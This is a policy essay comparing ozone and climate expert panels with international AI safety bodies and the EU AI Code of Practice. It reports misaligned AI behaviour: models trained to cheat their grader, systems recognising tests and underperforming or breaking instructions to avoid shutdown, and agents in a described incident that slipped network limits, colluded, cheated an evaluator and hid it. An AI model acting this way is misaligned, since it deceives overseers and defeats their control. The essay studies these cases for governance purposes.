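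The technology panel responded to complaints of bias by recommending a smaller committee and a check on members' commercial ties. In 2012 governments adopted stricter rules for the whole panel. Members must now declare their jobs, shares, patents and funding every year. Anyone who withholds any of this as confidential must stay out of discussions on related topics, and colleagues can exclude a member who has a conflict of interest. The rules do not treat strong opinions as a conflict, and people from industry can still serve. This is a sensible compromise, because banning them would also have removed much of the panel's knowledge. However, the rules came after the main fights over methyl bromide.

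### Did substitutes do the work?

Some scholars doubt that advice mattered much even for CFCs. Gareau argues that the treaty succeeded because it suited the largest producers. Large companies could absorb the cost of developing substitutes more easily than their smaller rivals could, and the new chemicals eventually earned them up to ten times as much as CFCs. Many multinational companies stopped using ozone-depleting chemicals well before the treaty required it. Gareau criticizes accounts that present the treaty as a triumph of science and cooperation, including those by Parson and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator.

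Methyl bromide is the best evidence for this view. The treaty and the procedure for expert advice were largely the same, but the producers had nothing else to sell, and the phase-out stalled. The comparison is imperfect because the exemption rule was also weaker and the experts were more divided. But the producers' interests probably explain some of the experts' division, and the growers' interests explain much of why the rule was weak.

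Governments signed the treaty in 1987, before substitutes for CFCs were ready, which counts against the simplest version of the argument, that substitutes came first and regulation followed. The CFC makers DuPont and ICI had stopped looking for substitutes in 1981, partly because of the cost and partly because some research had made ozone loss look less serious. According to the political scientist Karen Litfin, whom Gareau cites, DuPont changed its policy only when it expected regulation. The prospect of regulation gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, and the science made regulation more likely. Parson doubts that DuPont accepted the treaty for profit, and considers the requirement for regular assessments the treaty's most important achievement.

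The availability of substitutes is a weaker explanation for the phase-out of halons, a group of chemicals used in fire extinguishers. The halons committee could not at first agree on a phase-out, because the alternatives were imperfect, and proposed a 60% cut. But only a small part of the halon that people bought was used to put out fires. Much of the rest escaped in training, testing and accidental discharges. Industrialized countries reduced this waste and managed their existing stocks better, so they could end production by about 1993, long before substitutes were fully on the market. Gareau fairly attributes this to efficiency rather than science, but someone had to find the savings, and UNEP's synthesis lists the possibility of training and testing without halons among the technical findings of the period.

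The panels plausibly made the later cuts faster and deeper, though they cannot have caused the 1987 treaty, which predates them. UNEP's synthesis places their findings beside the decisions that followed. For example, the technology panel identified substitutes that would allow a virtual phase-out of CFCs by 1995 to 1997, and in 1992 governments brought the deadlines forward. But leaders of the panels helped write that synthesis, and the sequence alone does not show that governments would have decided differently without the advice. Expert advice seems to have worked best when important producers could accept the answer.

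### Reward-seeking as a set of decisions

Højmark and colleagues urge AI companies to audit their models for reward-seeking. A regulator that wanted to require such audits would have to make several more specific decisions:

| Decision | What the study offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which test should developers run? | A method that gave higher scores to models trained to cheat | An estimate of how often it misses a reward-seeking model |
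| When should they run it? | Evidence that the disposition can grow during training | Results from more than one training run |
| Which version should they test? | Results for snapshots without safety training | Results for the finished product |
| What result should delay a release? | No answer | Evidence linking a score to harm in real use |

The study is most useful for deciding when to test, since it gives a regulator good reason to require tests at several points in training, but it doesn't help in setting a limit.

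A government could ask a committee of experts about these gaps, as the ozone treaty's members asked about methyl chloroform. It could ask by what date, and at what cost, developers could test for reward-seeking several times in every large training run. It could also ask how often the test would miss a model that researchers had deliberately trained to please its grader. Experts could make progress on such questions within months, whereas they might argue for years about whether a model is aligned.

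The wording of the rule matters too, as the dispute over methyl bromide showed. If the rule lets a developer release a model whenever it considers the risk acceptable, a worrying test result may not affect its decision.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU has already turned some safety research into legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a code of practice gives them a way to comply. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with comments from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Nine of the experts led the chapter on safety and security. They included Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

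In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, cite legal provisions for their commitments rather than research papers. But many of the ideas come from alignment research:

- Developers must consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and the first tendency on the list is "misalignment with human intent".
- Loss of control is one of four risks that every developer must assess, along with cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
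- The definition of deception covers a model that notices a test and deliberately underperforms.
- The suggested test methods include "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw, such as the two that Redwood Research trained to cheat.
- Outside evaluators must, with some exceptions, have free access to a released model's written reasoning and to the version with the fewest safety measures.

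The code also requires developers to run lighter tests at points they choose during development, such as after using a certain amount of computation, and a full assessment before release. A test for reward-seeking would fit this schedule well, but the code does not specifically require one. The rule on outside evaluators does not entitle them to snapshots from training, so they could not rely on it to repeat the finding that reward-seeking grew.

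The code's most useful provision for new research requires developers to use evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of relevant research and practice. A new method could therefore become mandatory for developers without anyone rewriting the code. Deciding when a method has reached that point is difficult, and the ozone treaty has standing committees for such judgements. The code's drafters recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and continuing guidance from the European AI Office. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, they also called for a unit to follow the latest research, because this was "nobody's job" at the office.

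Developers also set many of the criteria themselves, so, as with methyl bromide, the party that wants permission has considerable influence over the standard. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that developers need not disclose what they count as safe, or when they stop testing, as decisions they have made. This is partly unfair, because the code makes signatories justify their criteria for acceptable risk and keep records of important decisions for the AI Office. But each developer can still choose different criteria, which makes the results hard to compare.

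### How the code stands now

The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies with the law. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta declined to sign. The AI Act still applies to Meta.

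Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and require developers to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser now support its work, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

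The office may lack the staff to use these powers fully. The drafters wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit, but Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36. Some duties are also still unclear. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report entirely about how to interpret the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Intermediaries can help with such practical problems. METR (2025), for instance, published an example of the safety framework the code requires, which any developer can adapt.

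The code shows that ideas from alignment research can reach a regulator when researchers help write the rules. It is too early to say how much the code has changed what developers do. Several already had safety frameworks, so some signatories may have promised little more than they were doing before.

### Where the comparison with ozone fails

The main difference is that engineers could put a new refrigerant in a refrigerator, measure how well it worked and estimate the cost, while no one can yet offer regulators a training method that reliably prevents reward-seeking. A committee could therefore give a date for introducing tests, but not for eliminating the problem. Halons may be a better model than CFCs. Regulators could limit exposure before such a method exists, for example by keeping models that have not passed certain tests away from work where deception would do serious harm.

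AI companies want models that do what customers ask, which gives them a commercial reason to solve part of the alignment problem. But a company that slows its training to investigate a warning may fall behind competitors, and it has no safer product ready to sell instead. In this respect it is more like a methyl bromide producer than like DuPont.

Governments could also measure whether the ozone controls were working. Ozone-depleting chemicals in the lower atmosphere peaked around 1994 and then began to decline, as the panels had predicted. Regulators have no comparable way to measure whether AI systems in general are becoming better aligned.

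Finally, AI models change within months, whereas a CFC molecule behaves the same way every year. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, time horizons would double about 13 times in the four years between two ozone reviews. EU law is also slow to apply to older models. The code's drafters named o3 as an example of a model that the strictest rules cover, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, including o3, into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

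Advisers on AI would therefore need a standing committee that could answer in weeks. They would also do better to study tests than individual models. A verdict on o3 is already of limited use, but an estimate of how often a test misses reward-seeking could help a regulator with several generations of models, as long as researchers kept checking it on new ones.

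## Legitimacy: the part governments play in the IPCC

Governments chose the ozone panels' questions but did not edit the answers, whereas they do both in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its 195 member governments approve, line by line, the summary that officials are most likely to read. This makes it hard for a government to complain that it had no say, but it also lets a few governments remove findings or delay a report.

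### Why governments replaced a group of six experts

After a conference of climate scientists at Villach, Austria, in 1985, UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, to which each nominated two experts. According to *Origin and Design* (2022), a history of the IPCC's founding, UNEP, the WMO and the United States thought the group lacked the status and composition that such an important issue required.

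In Cash and colleagues' terms, the group had credibility but too little legitimacy. Its members were experts, and one of them, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, became the IPCC's first chair. But governments had not chosen the six, and one observer compared them to private consultants to the heads of the three organizations. Six people also could not represent every region. Bolin told a colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part.

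American politics largely decided what replaced it. The US Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. Other agencies took the problem more seriously, and UNEP pressed the United States to act. As a compromise, the United States proposed an "intergovernmental mechanism", and the IPCC began work in 1988. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* adds that the Reagan administration feared further strong statements from independent scientists and preferred a body under government-appointed representatives. The government role that made the IPCC legitimate therefore also suited an administration that wanted to restrain it.

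Scholars and diplomats disagree about the effect of government involvement. The political scientist Hannah Hughes reports that Peter Haas, who popularized the idea of epistemic communities, thinks government control stifles the scientists. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, thought taking part had taught many officials about climate change and made them more willing to negotiate.

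### One assessment, step by step

The IPCC has three working groups, on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and mitigation (ways to limit warming). In each assessment cycle, every group writes a long report and a short summary for policymakers. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) describes the procedure and examines what a new panel on antimicrobial resistance could learn from the IPCC.

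| Step | What governments can do | What scientists can do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Decide whether to produce a report, and elect the bureau, the experts who lead the work | Lead the assessment once elected |
| Scoping | Change and approve the outline | Propose the outline |
| Author selection | Nominate authors, as observer organizations and the bureau also can | Choose among the nominees, through the leaders of each working group |
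| Drafts and review | Comment on drafts, without a power to change them | Write the chapters and decide how to answer comments |
| Approval of the summary | Reword or delete any line | Refuse wording that the chapters do not support |
| Acceptance of the full report | Accept or reject it as a whole | Keep control of the text, apart from changes that make it consistent with the summary |

Scoping gives governments influence over what a report covers, because a topic missing from the outline is unlikely to get a chapter. Early in the current, seventh cycle, delegates considered replacing the full assessment with a series of shorter reports on specific topics but decided to keep the usual format, according to *IPCC*, an article on the climate news site Carbon Brief.

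Scientists mostly control the drafting. Two coordinating lead authors run each chapter, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Outside experts and governments then review the drafts. Each government has a "focal point", an official who circulates drafts to the relevant ministries and collects their comments.

Governments gain influence at the approval session, which normally lasts five days. The working group's co-chairs, who are scientists, present the draft summary to the government delegates line by line. Delegates may object that a sentence is unclear, overstates the certainty of a finding or tells governments what to do. The authors attend and help find wording that everyone accepts. Because the IPCC works by consensus, one determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours.

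Until 1995, environmental and business groups could also intervene in these sessions. That year, participants saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, conferring with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, which seemed to be delaying the meeting. The IPCC then restricted interventions by outside groups. Today these groups can nominate authors and review drafts, but they have little say in the approval.

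### Do governments own what they approve?

The argument for approval is that a government cannot easily dispute a sentence its own delegates accepted. The findings then become a shared starting point for negotiations, and ministers can use them without asking whether a rival country's scientists wrote them. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck, 2022) treats governments' endorsement as a key element of the IPCC's perceived success. One of 18 IPCC participants interviewed for *Expert Advice and Global Environmental Governance* (2025) said the effect was to "take arguments about science off the table".

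Some evidence supports this. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, was a basis for negotiating the climate convention. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments assess their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", which formally uses IPCC reports as the best available science. But the interviewees had given years of unpaid work to the IPCC, so they had a motive to think it mattered. Hughes and her co-authors also concede that the IPCC may not have been the main cause of the convention.

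If governments gain ownership of the text by arguing over it, most can have little. About 120 of the IPCC's 195 members usually attend its plenary sessions, and research has consistently found that only about 40 take an active part in decisions and approvals, according to Hughes and colleagues. The rest may feel bound by a text they could have challenged, but this is a weaker kind of ownership.

Governments may also come to see the findings as their own well before the approval session. De Pryck stresses that ownership develops throughout the process, beginning with the decision to produce a report. Officials who review a draft have to learn the science and agree on a national position. Some of the IPCC participants and researchers whom Hughes and colleagues consulted thought that approving the outline and reviewing the drafts would be enough, leaving the final wording to the authors. The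 ozone panels support this view because governments acted on their reports without having edited them. But limiting a short list of industrial chemicals was easier than replacing fossil fuels, so governments had less reason to fight over the wording.

Approval also does not stop governments from disagreeing about what the findings mean. Hughes argues in *The Politics of Approval* (2024) that they continue this disagreement in the climate negotiations, using the new summary to support their positions. A government can also reject the whole process. In January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States, which did more than any other country to make the IPCC intergovernmental, would leave it.

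Approving a finding probably makes it more awkward for a government to deny it in later negotiations. But there is little evidence that this requires line-by-line approval rather than a say in the outline and drafts.

### What approval removes

Governments made the best-documented cuts at a session on the mitigation report in Berlin in April 2014. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained publicly that governments had deleted about three-quarters of the summary's text on the subject. Delegates also removed graphs that grouped countries' emissions by national income, because some middle-income countries feared that others would use these categories against them in the talks that led to the Paris Agreement. The graphs and the original chapter on cooperation remained in the full report.

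A less reliable account, the Pearls and Irritations opinion piece *IPCC*, is hostile to the approval process. It claims that Saudi Arabia blocked a sentence in the sixth assessment that named fossil fuel burning as the main cause of warming, and that the American, Saudi and Russian delegations weakened the sense of alarm in the 1990 summary.

A gap between a summary and its chapters does not prove that governments interfered. The Intercept (2022) pointed out that the latest mitigation report identified politics and corporate power as the real obstacles to climate action, but that the subject was missing from its summary, and it blamed the IPCC's authors. To show that delegates removed a finding, a researcher needs the draft that the authors brought to the session or testimony from someone who was there.

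In the Berlin case, governments left things out of the summary but did not make it false. Because the authors can refuse unsupported wording, governments are more likely to damage a summary by omission than by adding false claims. Omission is still serious, since the three main reports of the sixth assessment run to more than 8,000 pages and an official who reads only the summary is unlikely to discover what is missing.

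The same could happen to an alignment finding. Suppose governments had to approve a summary that included the reward-seeking study. A government that wanted to protect its AI industry could object to naming OpenAI, or insist that a result from one training run was too uncertain to include, though it could not make the authors report a gap smaller than 78 points. The objection about uncertainty would be hard to dismiss because the study does have limitations.

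### Who takes part

Legitimacy also depends on which countries' scientists write the report. Developing countries complained from the beginning that the IPCC treated climate change as a technical problem and neglected its connection with development. They also lacked data, trained scientists and enough officials to follow the panel's work.

The IPCC responded with several measures. A trust fund financed by governments and UN bodies pays for delegates and authors from developing countries to travel to meetings. Each working group has a co-chair from a developing country, and every chapter must have at least one, and normally two or more, lead authors from developing countries. IPCC staff now also brief delegates before plenary sessions.

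Authorship has become more balanced. In the sixth assessment, 35% of the experts came from the Global South and 34% were women. For the seventh, the IPCC appointed 664 authors, more than half of them from developing countries. The two regional figures may be based on slightly different country classifications, but the increase is large.

Having authors from a country does not ensure that they have much influence, however. Hughes and colleagues describe several remaining obstacles:

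- Approval sessions often overrun, and delegates whose travel the trust fund pays for may have to leave before the end, when governments settle the hardest questions.
- The country of the developed-world co-chair pays for most of the support staff, whose research networks have tended to shape the report.
- Some authors cannot get access to the journals they are supposed to assess, or have internet connections too poor for online meetings.
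- Authors without research assistants sometimes drop out because of the workload, but their names stay on the chapter.

Some of the problems lie with governments. For the fourth assessment, published in 2007, only half of developing countries' focal points nominated any authors, compared with more than 90% of those in developed countries. Some scientists complained that their focal points did not know who the relevant experts were, or gave more weight to politics than to qualifications.

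Attendance also varies. At the October 2025 session in Lima, 224 delegates represented 90 countries, according to the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat*. Those countries make up fewer than half the members. But some developing countries, including Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia, are among the most active governments in these meetings.

### A report that governments cannot schedule

The IPCC's thorough assessments take a long time. The sixth assessment reviewed more than 66,000 papers, and the fifth and sixth cycles each lasted about six and a half years (Climate Analytics, 2025). Some of that time goes to rounds of review and approval, whose rules have become more detailed as the IPCC has tried to protect itself from charges of political influence.

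The calendar has now become a political dispute in its own right. Governments used to adopt the timetable with little debate, but in the seventh cycle they have failed to agree on one at six sessions in a row. The next global stocktake ends in late 2028, and many countries want all three reports by then. Others want one or more of them later. Prerna Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options that remained after a week of talks in Addis Ababa in October 2026:

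| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The options differ little on the science report. The disagreement is over the other two reports, which cover the damage countries face and what they could do to reduce emissions.

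Both sides of the dispute over the report schedule appeal to fairness. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya are among the countries that want more time. India argues that a rushed schedule would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to take part, and Saudi Arabia adds that small government teams cannot review several long drafts at once. These concerns are reasonable, but several developing countries want the reports sooner. Vanuatu, a small island state, objected that a delay would deprive countries of information before important negotiations, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*.

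Some of the objections may be tactical. A government that expects an unwelcome report has a reason to want it after the stocktake. One official from a developed country told the news agency AFP that some of the arguments were "quite obviously quibbling" (The Jakarta Post, *UN climate experts hold tense Bangkok meet*, 2026), though the official's own side had an interest in dismissing them. The benefit of the faster schedule is also smaller than it seems, because the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, before the second and third reports would be ready under any of the four options.

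The dispute spread to the budget, since paying for a meeting in a particular year implies a timetable. The Addis Ababa session ended without a budget for 2027, and Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session described a "serious funding crisis". The IPCC was founded partly to give developing countries a voice, but most African countries were absent when governments decided its finances at an emergency online meeting in the first week of December. More than 30 African countries had warned that unreliable electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to join. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to, according to a later Carbon Brief *Q&A* (2026).

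Governments at the meeting agreed on a partial budget, which keeps the IPCC working for now, but they put off a decision on the timetable until a session in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had said that publishing all the reports by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

The dispute shows how legitimacy can reduce relevance. Consensus assures each government that the others cannot simply outvote it, but it also allows a minority to delay a report past the decision that most members want it to inform. The ozone treaty avoided much of this problem because its text set the deadline for expert reports.

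Such delays would harm an AI panel's work even more, because much of a report on the alignment of current models would be out of date before governments began to approve it.

### Lessons for antimicrobial resistance

Experts in other fields often propose "an IPCC" for their own. Hughes and colleagues asked what a panel on antimicrobial resistance (microbes' ability to survive the drugs used against them) should copy from the IPCC. Their study for the Center for Global Development, a think tank, draws on Hughes's research on the IPCC since 2008 and on interviews and group discussions with 14 people who had worked in the IPCC or studied it.

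They mainly recommend that the people who must act on a report help shape it, starting with the panel's own design. They also want poorer countries to have practical support from the start, including travel money, training and help finding experts. These lessons should transfer fairly well, because the reasons for them have little to do with the climate. Officials in any field are more likely to use a report that answers their questions, and scientists without access to journals cannot assess the literature on any subject.

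A panel's parent organization can limit which officials it reaches. The IPCC's parent bodies deal with weather and the environment, and most of its focal points work in environment departments or meteorological offices, which may have little authority over energy or finance. Antibiotic resistance spreads through farms as well as hospitals, so a panel under a health organization might reach health ministries but miss the officials who regulate antibiotics for livestock. An AI panel would have the same problem if its contacts were all in science ministries but defence or trade ministries made the decisions.

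Line-by-line approval is the IPCC feature least certain to be useful elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues advise the founders to decide first whether governments will be the main users of the reports, and so whether the panel needs to be intergovernmental, though they do not reject line-by-line approval. The IPCC's summaries feed into negotiations under a climate treaty, where a text that every government has accepted is especially useful. Antimicrobial resistance has no comparable treaty. A hospital choosing which antibiotics to restrict gains little from knowing that 195 governments agreed on a sentence, and may lose a good deal if the agreement took months.

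The study is a limited guide to design because most of its evidence comes from people inside or close to the IPCC. They can explain how it works but not how it would have fared without government approval. A few had also worked on ozone or biodiversity assessments, but the study does not compare those systematically. Its advice on supporting poorer countries rests on problems that participants saw for themselves, so it is firmer than its advice on how much control governments need.

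## How the international AI panels divide science from government

The two main scientific assessments of AI give governments much less control over the text than the IPCC does. Advisers nominated by governments comment on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*, but its chair decides the final text. Governments appoint the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, then leave the writing to them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Both can report an alignment finding within months, but governments have less reason than with the IPCC to treat the conclusions as their own.

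### The International AI Safety Report

The UK government commissioned the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with support from 28 countries and the European Union. Bengio's team presented an interim version in Seoul the following May, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues recount in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper. The first full edition appeared in time for the February 2025 summit in Paris. Short updates that October and November covered new capabilities and technical safeguards, and the second edition came out in early 2026.

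In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) counts 96 experts behind the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The advisers could comment and record dissent during drafting. Ireland's representative, for example, noted a concern that the tone of the interim version was "excessively negative". But the UK government set the procedures on its own and gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control, so no adviser could block any of the text.

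The report covers only the risks of general-purpose AI. It leaves out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already affect many people, and the benefits that many governments care about more. This narrow scope leaves plenty of room for alignment research but makes the report less relevant to a country that mainly wants to know how to build an AI industry.

The writers may use work that has not passed peer review. According to Bommasani, they choose sources for originality, impact and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views. The reward-seeking study could meet all three criteria, even though it appeared as a blog post and a preprint. But Pouget and colleagues point out that the process had no way to take in confidential company data. The writers could therefore cite OpenAI's published results but not ask to see the training run behind them.

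### How governments have used it

In its notice on the advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government says it expects them to promote the findings in their own countries. How well they can do this depends on who they are. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, who already has a route to ministers, whereas Brazil and Chile nominated academics. Australia had still not nominated anyone in July 2025, five months after the Paris summit.

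There is some evidence that governments pay attention. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* describes how, when the second edition appeared, digital ministers and experts met to discuss its findings and how to turn such evidence into practical tools and regulations. The United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, received the first edition more coldly. At the Paris summit, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

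The EU's Code of Practice may show the influence of Bengio and other researchers more than that of the report. It looks like a better example of the report's influence because it covers several of the same risks and Bengio helped to write both, but the researchers could have brought the same ideas to Brussels without the report. A meeting of ministers is evidence that they considered the findings, which is conceptual use, but it does not connect the report to any particular decision.

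### The UN panel's terms of reference

The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution calls for one report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and the panel may add thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary. The panel's work must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and must not cover military uses.

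More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The Secretary-General chose 40 and put the list to the Assembly. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs.

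The table compares the two bodies.

| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | UK government, with support from 28 countries and the EU | UN General Assembly |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Governments' part in choosing people | They nominate the advisers | They appoint all 40 members |
| Governments' part in the text | Their nominees comment on drafts | None, though the Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year |
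| Final say on the text | The chair | The members |
| Faster publications | Updates between editions | Thematic briefs |

Governments control who joins the UN panel and can also end it, because the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate at a review in its 2027–28 session. Between the appointments and that review, they have no formal power over the panel's findings. In Guston's terms, the Assembly is a principal with real control, while the scientific community is not, because it can criticize the panel's work but cannot remove a member or withhold money.

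### Why it has no government plenary

The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary, a meeting of all member governments that sets the rules and approves the summaries. The UN's AI panel has no plenary. Oweke explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted a way for governments to guide the panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used to negotiate on AI for the bloc of 134 developing countries, so this is one side's account.

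The public statements support it, however. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that when the Assembly adopted the resolution, the EU stressed the panel's scientific independence, while the developing countries' bloc spoke of sovereignty, equity and meaningful participation. The EU was worried about the panel's credibility and the bloc about its legitimacy.

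Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. While writing its first report, the panel therefore had to invent its own rules for choosing evidence, reviewing drafts and handling disagreement. Most of its members work in different countries and meet online, and most had little experience of the UN.

Governments did agree to keep the technology industry at a distance, but Oweke counts four members, a tenth of the panel, whose main job is at a large American technology company. The count leaves out companies elsewhere and lesser ties such as grants or consulting. Members from industry can be useful, as engineers were on the ozone panels, but those panels also eventually needed rules on conflicts of interest.

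### The vote on the members

Governments had created the panel by consensus but did not agree on its membership. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 member states cast no vote.

The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The representative objected to the panel's existence as well as its membership, so a better choice of members would probably not have resolved the objection. Two Americans still sit on the panel, because members do not represent their governments.

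Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated. Its delegate said this person had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. A rule that members serve in a personal capacity does little to reassure a government that doubts whether a particular member can do so.

The UK voted in favour but urged the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the procedures. Critics soon complained that the members had not done so.

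### The July 2026 report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, five days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel says its next report should be ready for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's report (2026) covers alignment as one subject among many, including health, jobs, children's rights and the lack of AI tools for most languages. It warns that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. It adds that leading systems are getting better at recognizing tests and could produce misleading results. The reward-seeking study raised a similar doubt about safety tests.

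The panel describes its text as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. This wording allowed 40 people from different disciplines to finish in four months, but readers cannot tell which points any member rejected.

Even at this pace, some figures were soon out of date. The panel reported that the length of certain software tasks AI could complete was doubling every four to seven months, but METR's November estimate of the doubling time was already shorter.

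### From the Hugging Face incident to the General Assembly

The panel's first thematic brief shows how an alignment finding gets from an investigation to governments. The brief covered the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and drew on METR's investigation, the two companies' disclosures and wider research. The panel published it on 21 September 2026, less than four weeks after METR's report.

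In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the members make several claims:

- The agents got around network restrictions, communicated when they were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps.
- Greater capability can help a misaligned system find loopholes and conceal what it does.
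- Training can produce misaligned goals, for instance when a model learns to exploit or tamper with the way it is scored.
- Failures can cross borders, and no company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.
- OpenAI's success in stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

The members also deliberately left some questions open. They gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. They made no recommendations, but gave governments options to consider by describing how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger.

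The claim about training matters most for alignment, but METR's investigation gave it the least support. OpenAI had excluded the origins of the agents' behaviour from METR's scope, so the panel had to rely on other research and on whatever OpenAI chose to disclose. That research can show only that training sometimes produces such behaviour, and a regulator would most want to ask OpenAI whether it did so in this case.

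### What happened to the message

The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post corrected versions at the same address. No government or UN office had to approve it. Oweke notes that thematic briefs also receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Speed was the reason for these choices. Heads of government were arriving in New York for the General Assembly's High-Level Week, and a brief that had gone through several rounds of review would have come out too late to reach them.

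The message became stronger on its way to the public. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" and quoted one member, the software engineering researcher Qinghua Lu, as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The UN's news service then reported, in a story reprinted as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), that current "firewalls" were unravelling. The panel's point was much broader than firewalls, which are a specific kind of network protection.

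Within a day, news reports had presented a brief without recommendations as a call for action. Lu did call for new safeguards, but a delegate who read only the news would have thought that the panel as a whole had recommended a policy. The IPCC guards against this partly by negotiating the short text that most officials read. The UN panel could more simply have its members check the press release as carefully as the brief.

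On 23 September, two days after the brief was published, Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI and international security, according to a photograph caption in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026). The subject was awkward for a panel that may not assess military AI. The press release had also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", a phrase that in the UN usually refers to the Council's work. Few alignment researchers have ever attended such a meeting, and Bengio's presence so soon after publication is a sign of relevance. The timing does not show whether the brief changed any government's position, since AI was already among the main subjects of that week.

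### Was it misalignment or negligence?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, who work on AI policy at Umeå University in Sweden, objected to the brief two weeks later. They begin by arguing that the panel, in choosing an incident with AI agents as its first case, presumed that something about agents had gone wrong, when the cause might have been ordinary failures of security and oversight at OpenAI.

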